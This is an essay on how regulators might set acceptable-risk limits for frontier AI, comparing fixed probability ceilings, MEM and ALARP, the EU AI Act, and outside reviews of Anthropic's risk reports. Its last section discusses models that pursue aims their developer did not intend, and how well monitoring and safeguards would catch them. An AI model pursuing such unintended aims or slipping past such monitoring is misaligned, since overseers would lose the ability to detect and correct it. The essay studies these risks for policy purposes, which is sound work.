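The table does not specify a period. If the limit of one in 100,000 applied to each model and companies released 50 models a year, the combined risk could reach about one in 2,000 a year. If it applied to the whole industry for a decade, the limit would be about 500 times stricter.

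The limit that Buhl and colleagues use specifies a time period but treats all events above 1,000 deaths alike. If an event that killed 1,000 people happened as often as the limit allows, it would cause an average of 0.0001 deaths a year, compared with 820 for an event that killed everyone. A regulator could fix this by setting stricter limits for events with more deaths, but would then have to decide how quickly to tighten them as the number of deaths rises.

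Neither paper derives its numbers from what people would accept from AI. *Affirmative safety* argues by analogy with older industries, especially nuclear power. One of its precedents resembles MEM. The US nuclear regulator wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. This is a fiftieth of the 5% that MEM allows.

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators, for example, worked out from aviation how much benefit to society justifies one death, using company revenues to measure the benefit. The same method would probably undervalue AI, because a developer's revenue may never reflect the benefits of a scientific discovery.

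### Should a number decide?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose a limit on risk, use it to work out which model capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and base their decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities. They do not propose a limit of their own. For example, a company might estimate that the risk of a biological attack would exceed its limit once a model could guide a novice through most of the work. It would then test for that ability and strengthen its safeguards if the model had it.

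A limit on risk is attractive because it directly concerns harm to the public and prevents a company from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But risk estimates for AI are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues think a limit should inform decisions, not settle them. For instance, a high estimate might oblige the company to notify its regulator or carry out more tests.

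A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The paper suggests asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as planning it, acquiring the material and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to skew the result, but small biases still multiply. If five assessors each put their step at half its true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

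Capability tests avoid some of this guesswork. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that they mostly show that harm is possible, and often neglect outside factors such as how many people would attempt an attack. The same score on a biology test could mean a much higher risk when several groups are looking for a weapon than when none are.

Raman and colleagues recommend generous safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds, but don't explicitly draw red lines themselves. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. The paper calls for companies to publish numbers, even if they are guesses, so that others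 can criticise them.

Publishing a guess is useful for that purpose, but much less useful for showing that a model meets a limit as low as 10⁻⁷. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

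### ALARP with no agreed bound on the loss

ALARP seems to need less precision because it does not depend on one exact limit. Koessler and colleagues mention it as one way to account for the cost of safety measures.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recommend ALARP for the kind of harm that MEM cannot handle. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest ALARP as a way around this problem, because a developer could still deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

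The same difficulty arises in the ALARP calculation. If the loss is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost is disproportionate. ALARP then requires every such measure, including not releasing the model.

Giving the loss a finite value avoids this, but the result then depends on a guessed probability. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 for each prevented death, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would count as about £19 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's yearly output. Suppose a safety measure costs £100 million and removes a tenth of the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, the verdicts are:

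| Probability of the event without the measure | Benefit of the measure | Highest cost the developer must accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £186 billion | £1.9 trillion | Must take it |
| 1 in 1 million | £1.9 billion | £19 billion | Must take it |
| 1 in 100 million | £19 million | £186 million | Must take it |
| 1 in 1 billion | £1.9 million | £19 million | May leave it out |

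The verdict changes at a risk of about one in 186 million. No test of a model could show whether its risk was above or below that level, and two honest experts could easily disagree about the risk by a factor of 1,000.

The value of the loss is just as doubtful. HSE's figure comes from what people would pay to avoid a small risk to themselves, which is a poor guide to what the survival of humanity is worth. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Including a trillion future people at the same value would make the loss over 100 times larger and lower the threshold to about one in 23 billion.

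The calculation is even more sensitive when the measure is to withhold the model. If releasing it would bring society £100 billion in benefits, a disproportion factor of 10 would rule out release at any probability above about one in 1.9 million, compared with one in 190,000 for a factor of 1. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does reasonably well in most.

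### Ranking measures and justifying omissions

Defenders of ALARP can reply that a developer doesn't need the total risk to decide which measures to take first. If every measure reduces the chance of the same catastrophe, the value of preventing it and its original probability affect them all equally. The developer can therefore compare them by the share of the risk that each removes for its cost. With invented figures:

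| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Share removed per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what the model does inside the company | £2 million | 10% | 5% |
| A month of outside testing before release | £20 million | 20% | 1% |
| Better protection against theft of the model | £50 million | 5% | 0.1% |

This order is the same whether the original risk is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. A developer that paid for better protection against theft but left out monitoring would have to explain why.

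The shares are still estimates, and measures can overlap. If outside testing finds most of the faults that monitoring would have caught, monitoring's share falls below 10% once the testing is in place. The developer also can't use the ranking to decide when to stop adding measures. The ranking can show that monitoring should come before theft protection, but not whether £50 million is too much to spend on theft protection.

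In Britain, employers first have to follow recognised good practice, which fills part of this gap without any calculation. For frontier models, this could mean that once several developers monitor their models in a certain way, any other developer has to do the same or show that its alternative works just as well. However, good practice in a young industry may be too weak. For example, if no developer protects its models well against theft, following the others' practice achieves little.

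Feakins and colleagues add that the search for measures has to start early. Many proposed safety cases for AI rest only on a finished model showing no dangerous behaviour in tests. They object that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. For a model that might help with weapons, they describe a sequence of steps, each of which the developer documents. The developer trains the model on human feedback to make it less likely to answer dangerous requests, then trains it further to address the requests that still get through. A named person then decides whether to accept the residual risk.

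Timing also affects what is practicable. Removing dangerous biology papers from the training data may cost little before training begins. Afterwards, it would mean training the model again, and the developer could argue that the cost was disproportionate. A regulator that first examined the model just before release would therefore have to accept the absence of safeguards that it could have required a year earlier.

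Koessler and colleagues report that ALARP has also been criticized in other industries for being vague, encouraging excessive caution and discouraging innovation. The first two complaints partly conflict, since a rule vague enough to excuse almost any omission would not make companies too cautious. But both could be true if some regulators interpreted the rule leniently and others strictly.

### Who bears the remaining risk

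A ranking by cost also does not show who is exposed to the remaining risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes this part of the safety case. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure starts at the top with an ethical argument that benefits, residual risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed, then moves down to arguments about the safety of each system that uses AI, and then to arguments about the models themselves.

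This structure works best when the model has a definite use. In one of the paper's examples, a satellite that detects wildfires must find 95% of the fires in its images and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The limit on false alarms works like GAMAB because it compares the satellite with an existing service.

A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer cannot set such requirements for every system that others build with it. But the ethical argument still applies. Habli and colleagues want developers to rule out arrangements in which some people bear risk and receive no benefit. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to cause. The developer might reply that the farmer benefits from medicines discovered with AI, but it would have to make that case openly. Under MEM, only the farmer's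 risk would count, while an ordinary ALARP calculation would add both the risk and the benefit to a total.

The paper calls for a "proportionate" approach to reducing risk but gives no formula for it. Its method can therefore show that risk is distributed unfairly, but not whether a developer has spent enough on reducing it.

### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

European lawmakers had a similar argument over the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments added a test of reasonableness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported the Parliament in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023).

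In the ALARP formula, "as far as possible" amounts to an infinite disproportion factor, because no cost justifies leaving out a measure that works. If the maker of a hiring tool could prevent two unfair rejections a year by spending £10 million on extra tests, a strict reading of the Commission's draft would require the tests. Under the Parliament's version, the maker could argue that they were unreasonable.

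Fraser and Bello y Villarino based their objection on experience with medical devices. European law already required manufacturers to reduce the risks of these devices as far as possible, and an international standard had treated this as similar to ALARP. The Commission objected to that reading in 2010, and a later version of the standard stated that European law left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Companies still considered costs, but the strict rule gave them a reason to hide it, and some consultants advised their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document.

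This does not show that the strict rule made devices less safe. A rule that allows open discussion of costs also gives a company more ways to excuse an omission. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values, and they want regulators and affected people to help make those judgements instead of leaving them to companies and standards committees.

The Act as adopted in 2024 draws on both sides. Article 9 requires developers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. But the article covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must also be judged acceptable, but the article does not give a number for this.

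Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a school place, but not frontier models as such. Separate provisions require the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 56, which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires measures in the codes of practice for these models to be proportionate to the risks and to consider their severity and probability. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, Article 9 applies to the tool and the other provisions apply to the model. The rule for the model is closer to ALARP, but it does not require costs to be *grossly* disproportionate before a developer may stop reducing risk.

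### Could anyone show compliance?

Experience alone could never show that a model meets a ceiling on the risk of extinction. By the formula used for cars, it would take 30 million years without an extinction to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10⁻⁷ a year. The 200,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* is too short to show, at that confidence, that natural extinction risk is below even MEM's original ceiling of 10⁻⁵ a year. A developer therefore has to rely on an argument about how the model works and how people use it.

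Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. It states its conclusions in words, describing severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in all situations as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

These words do not translate into probabilities close to the published limits. If "very unlikely" meant 1% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance that the model was severely misaligned and the safeguards would not stop it would be 0.4%. To keep the annual risk of catastrophe below 10⁻⁷, the chance that such a model would then cause one within a year would have to be under one in 40,000. Anthropic does not claim to have shown that the chance is this low.

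METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

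A regulator with a fixed ceiling could not tell whether the models meet it, because the reviewers' best guess is that they are safe enough but the evidence does not establish it. The same review would be more useful under ALARP. The regulator could require Anthropic to improve its safeguards now or justify not doing so, because if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, that protection may disappear with the next, more capable model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The regulator could ask for better monitoring without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

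However, the inspector would need access. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In a second project, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its publication could help other developers progress faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so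 full publication might not have settled the question.

The reviewers can also disagree with the company about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, even though a threshold is supposed to be easier to check than a level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

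Outside review can still improve a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR then reviewed planned changes and expected the company to include them in the public version. Unlike HSE, which can order a British employer to stop dangerous work, METR could only publish its opinion, and it needed Anthropic's consent to do so.
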